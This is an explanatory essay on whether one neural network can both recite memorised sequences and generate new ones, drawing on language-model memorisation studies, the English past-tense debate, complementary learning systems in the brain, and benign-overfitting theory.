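# Can one neural network both recall exact sequences and generate new ones, and does it need two learning algorithms?

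## What recalling a text and composing a new one ask of a network

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are called weights, and the network learns by changing them. A sequence model is a neural network that predicts or produces items in order, such as the words of a text or the notes of a tune. The best-known sequence models are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models read and write text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word.

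Language models have two abilities that seem to conflict. Many can continue a famous speech word for word from its opening, and can also write new paragraphs in response to an ordinary request. People do both too. An actor who can recite *Hamlet* also speaks in everyday conversation, mostly in sentences nobody has spoken before. Researchers have long disagreed about whether one learning algorithm can produce both abilities or whether each needs its own.

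### Learning by guessing the next token

A language model's output is a list of probabilities, one for every token that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with a four-word vocabulary in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. After "So long and thanks for", their example network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text.

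The network also learns by predicting the next token. During training it receives a stretch of real text and assigns probabilities to the token that follows. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Measured in bits, the loss is 1.2 if that probability was 0.44, 3.6 if it was 0.08, and zero if it was 1. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and *n* bits are the uncertainty of a choice among 2ⁿ equally likely options. Gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the average loss, and repeats this with the next batch of text.

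The procedure resembles a game in which the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) point out in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that developers now train language models essentially to play this game well. Even one of the small models in their study, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, has 1.23 billion weights, and Meta trained it on up to 9 trillion tokens.

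A model can reproduce a text from its prompt or from its weights. If a user pastes a whole play into the prompt, the model can copy it out. Jurafsky and Martin stress that prompting changes only the context, meaning the text the model is working from, and the temporary activity inside the network, so the weights stay the same. Recall from the weights, the kind of recall at issue here, is harder. The prompt contains only the opening line, and the model must produce the other 30,000 words from the traces that gradient descent left in the weights months earlier. The weights hold the play in the sense that they make the network give a high probability to the correct next word at each point. No particular weight stores a particular line.

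### How many sentences there are

With 1,000 nouns and 500 verbs, the frame "the NOUN VERB the NOUN" yields 1,000 × 500 × 1,000 sentences, or 500 million. They total 2.5 billion words, so a network could in principle be trained on all of them. C4, a collection of web text that Jurafsky and Martin give as an example, has 156 billion tokens and could hold the whole list about sixty times.

There are about 10²⁶ possible sequences of three such sentences, too many to list. If Llama's 9 trillion training tokens consisted only of these triples, with no repeats, they would cover roughly one in 200 trillion. A model that gives sensible probabilities to triples in general cannot have learned those probabilities by storing triples. Most of what it can write consists of novel combinations, which are well-formed sequences of familiar parts that did not occur in training.

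Real language behaves in the same way, even when people describe the same scene. According to American Mensa's *You Are a Language Inventor*, Richard Ohmann, a professor at Wesleyan University, showed 25 people a cartoon of a bear using a public telephone while a traveller waits. He asked each of them to describe it in one sentence and got 25 different sentences. A computer then calculated that the parts of those sentences could form 19.8 billion grammatical English sentences.

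Recall, unlike composition, requires a network to produce one particular sequence. If about ten words were plausible at each point in a 30,000-word play, the play would be one of 10^30,000 possible sequences. A network that gave the correct word a probability of 0.99 every time, and drew its words at random from its own probabilities, would make about 300 errors, and its chance of reciting the whole play correctly would be about 1 in 10^131. To have an even chance, it would have to average less than one error per 40,000 words.

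An easier way to recite is always to take the most probable word, which Jurafsky and Martin call greedy decoding. The right word then only has to be the most probable one at each step. But greedy decoding does not make a network that can compose able to recite. When the network has no particular text to follow, greedy decoding produces the same generic and often repetitive prose on every run. Recall differs from composition in the probabilities themselves, because it needs nearly all of the probability on one sequence rather than spread over a great many.

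### Why the two seem to conflict

The argument that recalling and composing conflict starts from the training objective. Pham's doctoral thesis, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), makes this argument for generative models in general. Training raises the probability of the examples in the training set, and the objective depends only on those examples. If nothing limited the form of the model, it would score best by dividing all its probability among them and giving none to anything else.

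Suppose the training set is a million different sentences from the 500 million that the sentence frame allows. A model that has learned only the frame gives all 500 million the same probability, so its loss is about 28.9 bits per sentence. A model that has only memorised the list gives each listed sentence a probability of one in a million, for a loss of 19.9 bits. Gradient descent reduces this training loss, and the memoriser's is nine bits lower. On a sentence outside the list, the frame model's loss is still 28.9 bits, while the memoriser's is infinite because it gives that sentence zero probability.

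Memorisation here means storing information about particular training examples that can't be inferred from general patterns, and generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in training. An older school of learning theory held that memorisation harms generalisation. Infinite Faculty's blog essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes the usual textbook picture, in which a curve that bends to pass through every data point makes wild predictions between them.

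One reason a network like Llama can't rely on memorisation alone is that its training text is too large to store. At a rough two bits per token, the text would come to nearly 15,000 bits for each weight in the network, and computers usually hold a weight in 16 or 32 bits. Even if repetition in the text cut that figure a hundredfold, the network could not store it all. It could easily store a single play, though. If each of the play's 30,000 words is a choice among ten, the play takes about 100,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of what 1.23 billion weights can hold. So a network of this kind has to generalise about most of its training text but still has ample room to store some of it verbatim.

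### Why they need not

In the example of the million sentences, a model could put half its probability on the memorised list and half on the frame as a whole. Its loss would be 20.9 bits on a listed sentence and 29.9 on a new one. Each is one bit more than the specialist's loss, which is a small increase for a model that does both jobs.

With a longer text, a network can do both jobs with almost no loss, because the context indicates whether to recall or compose. For example, a model might start by giving a one-in-a-million chance that the text is a particular play it knows, and otherwise expect ordinary English with ten equally likely words at every step. Each word that matches the play multiplies the odds in its favour by ten. The odds are even after six matching words and a million to one after twelve, when the model is almost certain of each next word. If a word differs from the play,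 the model rules the play out and returns to ten equally likely words. The same model can therefore be almost certain of the next word after the opening line of a known play and undecided after an unfamiliar line.

Measurements on real models show this pattern. Shim (2025), in *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, ran the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 on the openings of several old books and measured its uncertainty about the next token. After three tokens of context, the uncertainty was about 11.6 bits for both *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and Kant's *Critique of Judgement*. After 90 tokens, it was 1.67 bits for Kant, equivalent to about three equally likely options, and 0.17 bits for *Alice*, which means the next token was almost certain.

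Kant's book may well have been in the training data too, and his prose is harder to predict than a children's story. But that difference in difficulty can hardly account for a figure as low as 0.17. Scheibner and colleagues still found up to a handful of bits per word in web text, even with contexts thousands of characters long. Shim reasonably takes the collapse on *Alice* as a sign that the model was trained on the book.

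*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tested how well dozens of models could give the next word after fragments of 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, and a few obscure recent works for comparison. Larger models did better on the famous texts, so consistently that a single score from these tests predicted the size of 19 openly available models to within a factor of two. Accuracy tended to stop improving once the fragment reached about 24 tokens. That is about what one would expect, since twelve words were enough in the worked example above.

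Certainty by itself is weak evidence of recall, though, because some text is predictable to anyone. Scheibner and colleagues found that as the context grows, a larger share of the tokens in ordinary web pages becomes almost perfectly predictable. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) sorts passages that a model wrote with near-certainty by how many exact matches they have in its training data. Some had none, and others were stock phrases found in more than fifty places. Only about a fifth had at least one match but few enough for a person to look through.

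One remedy is to measure how much the opening contributes. The method in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) divides the probability of a continuation given its opening by its probability without the opening. A passage of ordinary fiction scored 1.48, so the opening made the continuation only about 1.5 times as likely. High scores went to texts that only someone who had seen them could continue, such as web addresses, niche material and legal boilerplate that appears verbatim on many sites.

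None of this proves that a neural network can learn both abilities by gradient descent. The half-and-half model is only a calculation, with its two halves put in by hand. In a real network the same weights serve many texts, and a change that fits one text may spoil the predictions for another. Infinite Faculty gives a reason for optimism. A pattern that many examples share repeatedly pushes the weights in the same direction, so the network learns it quickly, while an oddity affects predictions only for similar inputs. Whether that holds for whole plays as well as for single odd facts has to be tested by experiment.

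### Three things that "separate" can mean

The half-and-half model also doesn't specify how it would be built. The list and the frame could be two programs, two regions of one network, or two descriptions of what a single set of weights does, and the probabilities would be the same in every case. So we can't determine whether recall and composition need separate machinery until we specify what would be separate.

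A learning algorithm may mean a learning rule, the procedure that changes a network's weights. Gradient descent is one such rule. Another is Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between units that are active together or in succession. A network that learned to compose by gradient descent and to recite by Hebbian learning would have two learning algorithms in this strict sense, even if both rules changed the same weights.

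Recalling a text and composing a new one may differ in the store they use, the place where the learned information is held. A language model that searches a database of documents has a store outside its weights, and so does a model with a play pasted into its prompt. The network that reads from the store may have learned everything it does by gradient descent alone.

Or it may be a part of one network. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights, but training could leave some of them used mainly for reciting and others mainly for grammar. Since nobody would have designed this division, researchers would have to find it by examining the parts of the trained network.

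The answer can therefore be yes in one sense and no in another for the same system. An ordinary language model that recites a text when given its opening line has one learning rule and one store, and may or may not have separate parts. The theory of complementary learning systems holds that brains pair a fast learner of particulars with a slow learner of general structure. This is mainly a claim about stores and speeds, and learning at two speeds does not require two rules. Much disagreement comes from confusing these senses. Finding a cluster of weights that recite text does not show that the network needed a second algorithm. A database might also do the job better even if a network can manage with a single algorithm.

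Three views are in contention.

On one view, the same mechanism recalls texts and composes new ones, and a single network learns general patterns and particular texts together under one learning rule. Pham goes further and treats recall and creation as two outcomes of the same retrieval process.

Storing exact sequences and extracting patterns place opposing demands on a system, so one that does both well needs a second learning rule, or at least a second store. Linguists had an early version of this argument about the English past tense, over whether the same mechanism produces "walked" and "went". Infinite Faculty suggests that some kinds of generalisation may depend on a separate record of exact experiences.

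Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" suspect that the models produce text that seems new by joining smaller pieces they have memorized. Every new sentence reuses old words, so this view is substantive only if the pieces are longer than single words and a model fails when it has no such pieces to draw on.

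## Evidence from people and brains

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", and a speaker who has just learned the verb "to spam" can say "spammed" at once. Speakers apply this pattern to new verbs much as they use grammar to form new sentences. About 180 verbs are irregular, and speakers have to memorize a form like "went" because they can't work it out from "go". Since the 1980s psychologists and linguists have used the past tense to test whether one mechanism can both recall memorized forms and produce new ones.

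### One network for "walked" and "went"

Children learn the past tense in rough stages. They begin with a few common verbs, most of them irregular, and get them right. Later they say "goed" and "comed", even if they used the correct forms before. At this age, a child told that a man likes to "rick" will say that he "ricked" yesterday. The correct irregular forms return over several years. An obvious explanation is that the child memorises some words, then discovers a rule, then learns which words are exempt from it.

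*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) described a network that went through similar stages with no past-tense rule written into it. It had 460 input units for the sound of the verb and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense, with every input connected to every output. Each unit stood for a combination of features in three neighbouring sounds, such as a vowel between two nasal consonants. After each verb, the training program compared the output with the correct past tense. It slightly raised the weights from all active inputs to any output unit that was wrongly off, and lowered them for any that was wrongly on. The program used this one error-correcting rule, a close relative of gradient descent, for both regular verbs like "walk" and irregular verbs like "go".

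A toy version in the same chapter shows how a rule and an exception can share weights. It has eight input and eight output units. Each input pattern switches on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two numbers and swap 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. Of the 18 possible patterns, 17 follow the rule, and the exception, 1-4-7, stays the same.

A simplified set of weights can do this. Output unit 8 receives +10 from input unit 7 and −10 from input unit 8, which produces the swap. It also receives −7 from input unit 1 and −7 from input unit 4. On the pattern 1-5-7 the total is 3, so output unit 8 still comes on, as the rule requires. On 1-4-7 the total is −4, so it stays off. Output unit 7 has the same weights with the signs reversed. The exception consists of two small adjustments, with no separate store, that outweigh the rule only when both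 1 and 4 are present.

Rumelhart and McClelland's toy network reached such weights slowly. They first trained it on the exception and one regular pattern, and it got about 90% of the output units right. After ten rounds with all 18 patterns, it applied the rule to the exception as well, like a child who has started to say "goed". After 40 rounds it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, but after 500 it was nearly always right.

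Rumelhart and McClelland began training their full-scale network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten rounds they added 410 more, of which 334 were regular, and trained on all 420 for another 190 rounds. For about 20 rounds after they added the new verbs, forms like "comed" got more support than "came". By the end the network made almost no errors on the 420. They then tested it on 86 verbs it had not been trained on, and it got more than 90% of the sound features right. For "weep" it produced both "weeped" and "wept", and for "cling" both "clinged" and "clung". For a few ordinary verbs, including "jump" and "pump", it gave no clear answer.

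### Words and rules

Two years later, Pinker and Prince published a long reply, *On Language and Connectionism*. (Connectionism is the approach that explains thought by networks of simple units.) They praised the network as explicit and mechanistic, but listed eight faults. Its coding by sound triples could not represent some words. The network could learn rules that no human language has, and failed to learn many that languages do have. It also had not mastered the English past tense, and gave "membled" as the past of "mail".

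They also rejected its account of children's errors. The network's performance dipped after its training suddenly jumped from ten verbs to 420, most of them regular. Later counts found no such jump in the verbs children hear. The share of regular verbs in parents' speech did not predict when children began to say "goed", or how often they said it.

Steven Pinker and his colleagues instead proposed two mechanisms, in a theory called words and rules. To produce the past tense of "hold", a speaker searches memory and finds "held", which blocks the rule. For "spam" the search finds nothing, so the rule adds "-ed" by default. The rule can apply to any verb, regardless of its sound, meaning or frequency. The memory for irregular forms works more like Rumelhart and McClelland's network. Similar words support each other, which is why people sometimes accept "splung" as the past tense of an invented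 verb, "spling". Pinker's group later linked the two mechanisms to two brain systems, one for facts and one for skills.

They pointed out that people will add "-ed" to an invented verb like "ploamph", which sounds like no English verb, but extend irregular patterns only to verbs that sound like existing irregulars. People also say that soldiers "ringed" the city, not that they "rang" it. This verb comes from the noun "ring", so on Pinker's account it is not linked to "rang", the stored past tense of the other verb "ring".

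The most direct evidence for two systems came from people with brain damage. One patient with damage towards the front of the left hemisphere gave the correct past tense for 69% of irregular verbs, 20% of regular verbs and 5% of invented ones. Other patients, who had trouble finding words but spoke grammatically, did worse on irregular verbs than on regular ones. These opposite patterns suggest that the rule for regular verbs and the memory for irregular ones depend on separate systems in different parts of the brain.

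### The reply from one mechanism

McClelland and Patterson answered these points in 2002 in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, part of a paired debate with Pinker's side. A child who discovers a rule should start using it suddenly, and Pinker's group had cited a boy named Adam, whose use of "-ed" where it was needed rose from 0 to 100% within three months. But the 100% was based on only eight observations. Taken as a whole, the same records for Adam and two other children suggest a rise over about a year, and a fuller count suggested an even more gradual one.

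The "-ed" ending also does not apply evenly to all verbs. One collection had more than 300 English verbs ending in a sound like the "sh" of "rush" or the "f" of "laugh", and all of them were regular. People rated the "-ed" forms of invented verbs with such endings higher than those of equally natural-sounding invented verbs from groups where "-ed" is less reliable. Meaning also affected which past tense people chose. When the context suggested that "frink" was a kind of drinking, people tended to say "frank", and when it suggested something like blinking, more of them said "frinked". A rule based only on whether the word was a verb would produce neither the effect of sound nor the effect of meaning.

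McClelland and Patterson's answer on brain damage is the most telling, because it removes the effect instead of reinterpreting it. Regular past tenses are harder to pronounce. In the original test they ended in an average of 2.0 consonants, against 1.2 for irregular ones. With several colleagues, McClelland and Patterson found ten patients who all did better on irregular verbs, with 37% correct against 20% on regular verbs. When the researchers used lists matched for difficulty of pronunciation, the patients scored 26% on irregular verbs and 29% on regular ones. The patients still read irregular verbs aloud better, 41% against 27%, which the researchers attributed to words such as "ground" and "rose" that are also names of concrete things. That explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

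They also argued that the irregular verbs are evidence against the two-mechanism account. "Kept" retains the consonants of "keep" and adds a "t", as "stepped" does with "step", and only its vowel is irregular. By their count, 177 of 181 irregular forms share part of the regular pattern, and "went" is one of the few exceptions. A network that runs every verb through the same connections can use this partial regularity without a separate mechanism. If speakers retrieve irregular forms whole from memory, the regularity plays no part in producing them.

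This is the strongest argument for one mechanism, and it applies well beyond verbs, because most texts that people recite are also partly regular. *Hamlet* is in English, so a network trained on English only has to store where the play departs from what it would otherwise predict.

Yet McClelland and Patterson concede that a rule-based theory could match all their evidence if its rules had graded strengths, grew stronger gradually, and took account of sound and meaning. Experiments might then be unable to distinguish it from their own theory. Pinker and Prince, who defended rules, had raised a similar possibility, that networks might be the hardware on which rules run. On either view, a single trained network could contain something that deserves to be called a rule, and we could not tell from behaviour alone whether it did. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) called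 the past tense a minor part of one language's grammar and attributed the uproar over the network to its implications for everything else.

### Invented words in language models

Today's language models handle the past tense easily, so researchers have needed a harder test. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) used nouns made from adjectives. Adjectives ending in "-able" almost always take "-ity" (availability), and those ending in "-ish" take "-ness" (selfishness). Adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. These last two groups are useful because rules and analogies make the same predictions for a regular pattern and differ only where the pattern varies.

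The model was GPT-J, an older open model whose training text is public. Hofmann and colleagues gave the relevant words from that text to two simpler programs. One worked out rules and applied the most reliable rule that fitted a new word. The other stored every word and chose the ending whose stored words had the greater total similarity to the new word. Each program had two versions, one counting each distinct word once and the other counting every occurrence. The team invented 50 adjectives for each of the four adjective endings and compared the programs' choices with GPT-J's.

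All the programs matched GPT-J equally well on adjectives ending in "-able" and "-ish". On "-ous" adjectives, the analogy program that counted every occurrence agreed with GPT-J 70% of the time, against 66% for the better of the rule programs. The figures for "-ive" were 69% and 66%, a gap too small to be statistically reliable. The invented word "pepulative" shows why the programs differ. Most similar adjectives take "-ity", but "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times. GPT-J favoured "pepulativeness", in line with the more frequent word.

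Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J generalises by similarity to stored examples and not by rules. A lead of a few points, clear for only one ending, is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Their other evidence is better. For nouns in GPT-J's training data, they measured how strongly the model favoured the form it had seen over the one it had not. For every ending, including the almost perfectly regular "-ish", the preference was stronger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred ten times or fewer. If GPT-J built "selfishness" by rule each time, the word's frequency should not matter. So GPT-J does store even perfectly regular words. This does not rule out that it also uses a rule, and the words-and-rules theory has always allowed speakers to store some regular forms.

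Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native speakers to choose between the two endings for the same invented words. The analogy program that counted each distinct word once came closest to their choices, with 76% agreement on "-ive" and 64% on "-ous". GPT-J agreed with them 63% and 50% of the time, and GPT-4, a much larger model, 44% and 40%. People seem to go by how many different words follow a pattern, while these models give extra weight to words that were common in their training data. Neither model is recent, so newer ones may not show the same gap. But the result suggests that memory of particular words affects the making of new ones more directly in language models than in people.

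### Why a network forgets

Rumelhart and McClelland kept training their network on its first ten verbs while it learned the other 410. If they had stopped, it would probably have lost much of what it had learned about those ten. This kind of loss is called catastrophic interference. Researchers documented it in 1989 and 1990, and it is the main reason some neuroscientists think learning needs two systems.

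Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland give the example of a lion at a watering hole in their 2016 review, *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* Suppose a tiny network estimates danger by adding up the weights of the features present. It treats an antelope at the watering hole as harmless because "watering hole" and "horns" both have a weight of 0. When a lion appears there, "watering hole" and "mane" should add up to 1. Because both features are present, gradient descent raises both weights equally, to 0.5. The lion now scores 1, but the antelope scores 0.5, although nothing about antelopes has changed. Training on the antelope alone then lowers "watering hole" and "horns" by 0.25 each, which returns the antelope's score to 0 but reduces the lion's to 0.75.

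Interleaved training, which mixes old and new examples, avoids this. If training alternates between the lion and the antelope and changes the weights only slightly each time, the lion raises the shared weight and the antelope lowers it. The weights settle at ⅓ for "watering hole", ⅔ for "mane" and −⅓ for "horns", so the lion scores 1 and the antelope 0. Training on one animal at a time kept overshooting this solution.

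The problem is worse in a network with several layers, because nearly every weight takes part in nearly every answer. Ans, Rousset and colleagues point out in *Self-refreshing memory in artificial neural networks* that the same property lets such a network generalise and makes it forget. Because similar items share weights, learning one item changes the network's response to the others. A network with separate weights for each item would neither forget nor generalise.

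### Two speeds of learning

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly based a theory of the brain, called complementary learning systems, on this difficulty. Kumaran and colleagues restate its two reasons why general knowledge has to build up slowly. First, each experience is only one sample of the world, and a learner that takes small steps averages over many samples instead of fitting the latest one. Second, the best value for each weight depends on all the others, so early in training the signals for how to change it are weak and noisy.

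But an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole can't wait to average over many visits. It needs to avoid the place after one encounter. If it learned about the lion quickly in the same connections that hold its general knowledge, it would damage that knowledge. So it needs a second place to record single experiences quickly, and a way to transfer them gradually to the first.

In the theory, the slow learner is the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. The fast one centres on the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe. The hippocampus gives each experience its own pattern of active cells, with little overlap even between similar experiences. It then strengthens the connections among those cells, a kind of Hebbian learning. Later, activating part of the pattern can bring back the rest, so the sight of the watering hole brings back the memory of the lion. During sleep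 and rest the hippocampus reactivates these patterns, and this replay gives the neocortex its interleaved training. Kumaran and colleagues note that the hippocampus is not enough on its own, because it has limited capacity and because keeping similar experiences apart discards what they have in common.

Damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain fits this account. Patients have great difficulty forming new memories and lose many recent ones, but they keep their language, reading and general knowledge. Older memories suffer less, as expected if the neocortex has gradually taken them over. The review also describes an experiment on mice that, unlike the evidence from patients, is causal. Researchers used light to block the output of one part of the hippocampus after learning. Replay decreased and the mice failed to consolidate the memory properly.

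A system with two memory stores that learn at different speeds doesn't necessarily need two learning rules. Ans and colleagues addressed catastrophic interference with two networks that both learn by backpropagation, the usual way of computing the changes that gradient descent makes. One network learns new material and the other holds the old knowledge. To preserve that knowledge without reusing the original examples, the program feeds random inputs into the old network and records its outputs. These input-output pairs reflect what the old network has learned, and the program mixes them with the new material to train the other network. It then uses the same method to copy the updated knowledge back to the old network.

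They designed the system to learn sequences one after another, and it did so without catastrophic forgetting. Rehearsing single steps in no particular order, each with a record of the network's own state as context, worked, but rehearsing whole invented sequences did not. Their result shows that learning one thing after another does not require a second learning rule, though it may require a second network or at least a source of old examples. Arguments about the brain often conflate these two requirements.

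The theory separates what someone met once and recently, which depends on the hippocampus, from what they have met many times, which depends on the neocortex. This is not the same as the difference between reciting and composing. An actor learns *Hamlet* over weeks of rehearsal, spread among other activities, which is just what the slow-learning neocortex needs. Kumaran and colleagues say that slow networks can handle unusual items as well as general patterns, provided the items occur often. The irregular past tense "went" is such an item, and a much-rehearsed speech may be another.

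The theory has changed in other ways since 1995. Kumaran and colleagues cite evidence that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it already knows. They also allow for selective replay, in which rewarding or novel experiences are replayed disproportionately often, so an animal can learn more from a rare encounter with a lion than from many uneventful days.

In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (2023), Weinan Sun, Madhu Advani and colleagues proposed that memories move from the hippocampus to the neocortex only as far as this improves generalisation, while unpredictable details stay in the hippocampus. They modelled the neocortex as a network that learns by gradient descent and the hippocampus as a notebook that stores examples exactly and replays them. When the world was fully predictable, the more replay the better. When examples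 contained noise, long replay made the cortical network fit the noise, and its predictions for new cases got worse.

On this account, a brain needs an exact record partly to keep the details out of the network that generalises. This is the best argument in this literature for keeping verbatim recall separate. But this argument depends on the size of the generalising network and the kind of noise. A network with plenty of spare capacity may store the details without generalising worse.

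### Where the division blurs

If the hippocampus only recorded and the neocortex only generalised, people with hippocampal damage would be unable to remember recent events but could still imagine future ones normally. Demis Hassabis, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues tested this in 2007 in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*. They asked five patients with damage to both hippocampi to describe new scenes, such as lying on a beach in a tropical bay. Compared with healthy volunteers, most of the patients gave fragmentary descriptions with little sense of spatial layout, although one performed normally. But in 2010 Larry Squire's group reported that patients with damage limited to the hippocampus could imagine future events about as well as healthy people. At most, then, the hippocampus helps compose some kinds of scene. Patients with such damage still speak in new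 sentences, so composing language seems to need it much less.

The hippocampus is thought to store past experiences, but in rats it also produces sequences that the animal never experienced. As a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire one after another, each at its own place. When the rat rests, the same cells often fire again in the same order, about ten times faster, which is called replay. In *Hippocampal replay is not a simple function of experience* (2010), Anoopum Gupta and colleagues recorded rats in a maze with two loops. Some of the replayed sequences joined stretches of the maze into paths that the rats had never run.

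In one common memory task, people study pairs such as A-B and B-C, and the experimenter then asks about A and C, which never appeared together. Kumaran and colleagues propose that A retrieves the memory of A-B, and the hippocampus then feeds B back in as a cue that retrieves B-C. These two retrievals link A to C, although neither record contains that link and no slow learning has taken place. So an exact store can support a kind of generalisation, as long as its output can serve as its next input. A language model writes text by a similar loop, since each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next.

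People's memory for melodies is constructive, which again blurs the boundary between recall and generation. In *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (Zhou, Nagy and colleagues, 2026), 96 people learned five real melodies online. Each melody had six segments of about 15 notes. For each of the first five segments, participants copied the notes one by one, then tried to play the segment from memory. They then had to make up the sixth.

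People recalled the melodies poorly, getting 46% of the notes wrong. Random playing would have given an error rate of 83%, and guessing each note from the one before it would have given 64%. Zhou and colleagues counted how often people's errors fell into each of four categories. Errors that simplified the melody, such as turning an uneven passage into a regular run, were by far the most common, with a rate of 0.29. Repeats of earlier notes came next at 0.055. People also paused occasionally, which divided their recall into runs of about five notes.

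The researchers compared five computer models of what the participants might be storing. One stored stretches of melody verbatim and reused them. Others stored short recipes, such as "start at D and go up three steps", which they could combine and reuse. The best model kept two libraries of recipes, one for the current melody and another for all the melodies so far. It fit 53 of the 96 participants best, while the verbatim model was best for only two. The pauses tended to fall where the two-library model moved from one recipe to the next. The libraries that the researchers inferred from a person's recall also predicted the notes that the person later made up better than any rival model did.

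For these melodies, people seem to use the same building blocks to recall a sequence and to invent a new one. That fits the single-mechanism view and suggests that the building blocks are not fixed strings of notes. But participants had very little practice, and someone who gets almost half the notes wrong after one attempt is reconstructing a melody rather than reciting it. A pianist who has played a piece for years might well store it differently. The experiment also did not record brain activity, so the word "library" here describes only the participants' behaviour.

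### From brains to artificial networks

Kumaran and colleagues say that intelligent agents "must possess two learning systems". The case is good for animals, whose experiences arrive one at a time, in an order they do not choose, and cannot be revisited. These conditions don't apply to a language model in training. Its developers keep the whole training text, shuffle it, and can show it to the network as often as they like, so they can get the interleaving that replay may provide in the brain with little effort. A famous speech also appears on many web pages, so the network sees it repeatedly and at intervals, as an actor does in rehearsal.

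The argument for two systems is therefore much weaker for a text that was in the training data from the start. It applies again when someone adds a new text to a finished model without training on the old material, because the network then faces the full lion problem.

When brain damage harms one ability and spares another, it shows that the two depend at least partly on different parts of the brain. It does not show that those parts learned by different rules, since one rule can produce specialised parts if they receive different inputs or have different connections. Nor does it show that a network with only one part would fail. Rumelhart and McClelland's network showed that one rule and one set of weights were enough for 420 verbs, but this is true however children learn verbs, so it cannot settle whether they learn the same way.

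The part of this research that carries over best is catastrophic interference, which researchers first found in artificial networks. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly later used it to explain why the brain has a hippocampus. For a network that must both recall exact sequences and generate new ones, its lesson is as much about the order and repetition of training as about the number of learning algorithms.

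## Theory: one network that learns rules and stores exceptions

Rumelhart and McClelland's toy network stored one exception alongside a rule by making a few small changes to its weights. Theorists have since asked whether a network can do this for thousands of arbitrary exceptions without spoiling the rule. Most of their work concerns classifiers, networks that give each input a single label, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. The simplest exception for a classifier is an example with a random label, which no general pattern could predict.

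### Why memorising looked harmful

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews classical statistical learning theory, which compares a classifier's error on its training examples with its error on new ones. The possible gap depends on the capacity of the set of classifiers the learner chooses from, meaning how well that set can fit arbitrary labels.

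Suppose a learner picks one of a million classifiers after seeing 50,000 examples. A standard bound then puts its error on those examples within 1.4 percentage points of its error on new ones, with 99% confidence. If the set instead has a classifier for every possible way of putting two labels on those examples, 2^50,000 in all, the same bound allows a gap of 59 points. That guarantees nothing, since random guessing is wrong only half the time. The practical advice was to choose a less flexible model or to add regularisation, a penalty on complexity, usually on large weights. Either way, the learner would give up some fit to the training data.

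Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this explained little about neural networks. They took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one. A network with 1.65 million weights still learned the assigned label of every training image. It scored 9.78% on new images, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels without regularisation, the same network also learned every training label, but scored 86% on new images. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger network learned over 95% of about a million random labels.

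This result doesn't contradict the classical theory, because a bound that guarantees nothing doesn't rule out good performance. But capacity can't explain why the network generalised, since it was the same whether the labels were real or random. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and their error on new images rose steadily as the share of random labels grew. So the networks learned whatever pattern remained while also storing the labels that didn't fit it.

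Storing a random label also does little to determine how a network will treat other inputs. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) compares networks that learned the same random labels from different starting weights. Their predictions matched on the training images but differed substantially on unseen ones.

### How a model can absorb noise

A simple example is a model that predicts a number by adding up weighted features. Each of its 100 training examples has one main feature, either +1 or −1, and 10,000 tiny features, each +0.01 or −0.01 at random. The correct answer is a fixed multiple of the main feature, but each training label includes a random error. With 10,001 weights and 100 examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the labels exactly, errors included. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares.

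All the examples share the main feature, so the most efficient way to fit what they have in common is to give that feature a large weight. The label errors differ from example to example, and the tiny features can fit them because together they form a nearly unique fingerprint for each example. The learner corrects an example's output by adding a little of its fingerprint to the weights. A new example matches that fingerprint only by chance, so its output moves by about 1% of the correction, up or down. All 100 corrections together move it by about 10% of a typical label error, which adds about 1% of the label noise variance to the squared error.

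Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, proved a general version. Fitting the noise adds prediction error equal, up to a constant factor, to the variance of the noise times (k/n + n/R), where n is the number of examples, k is the number of strong directions in the data and R is the effective number of weak ones. In the example above, k/n is 1/100 and n/R is 100/10,000, so each contributes 1%. Researchers call the overfitting benign when this added error is small, which requires far more weak directions than examples. Infinite Faculty describes the result as a model that is distorted only near the memorised examples and follows the general pattern everywhere else.

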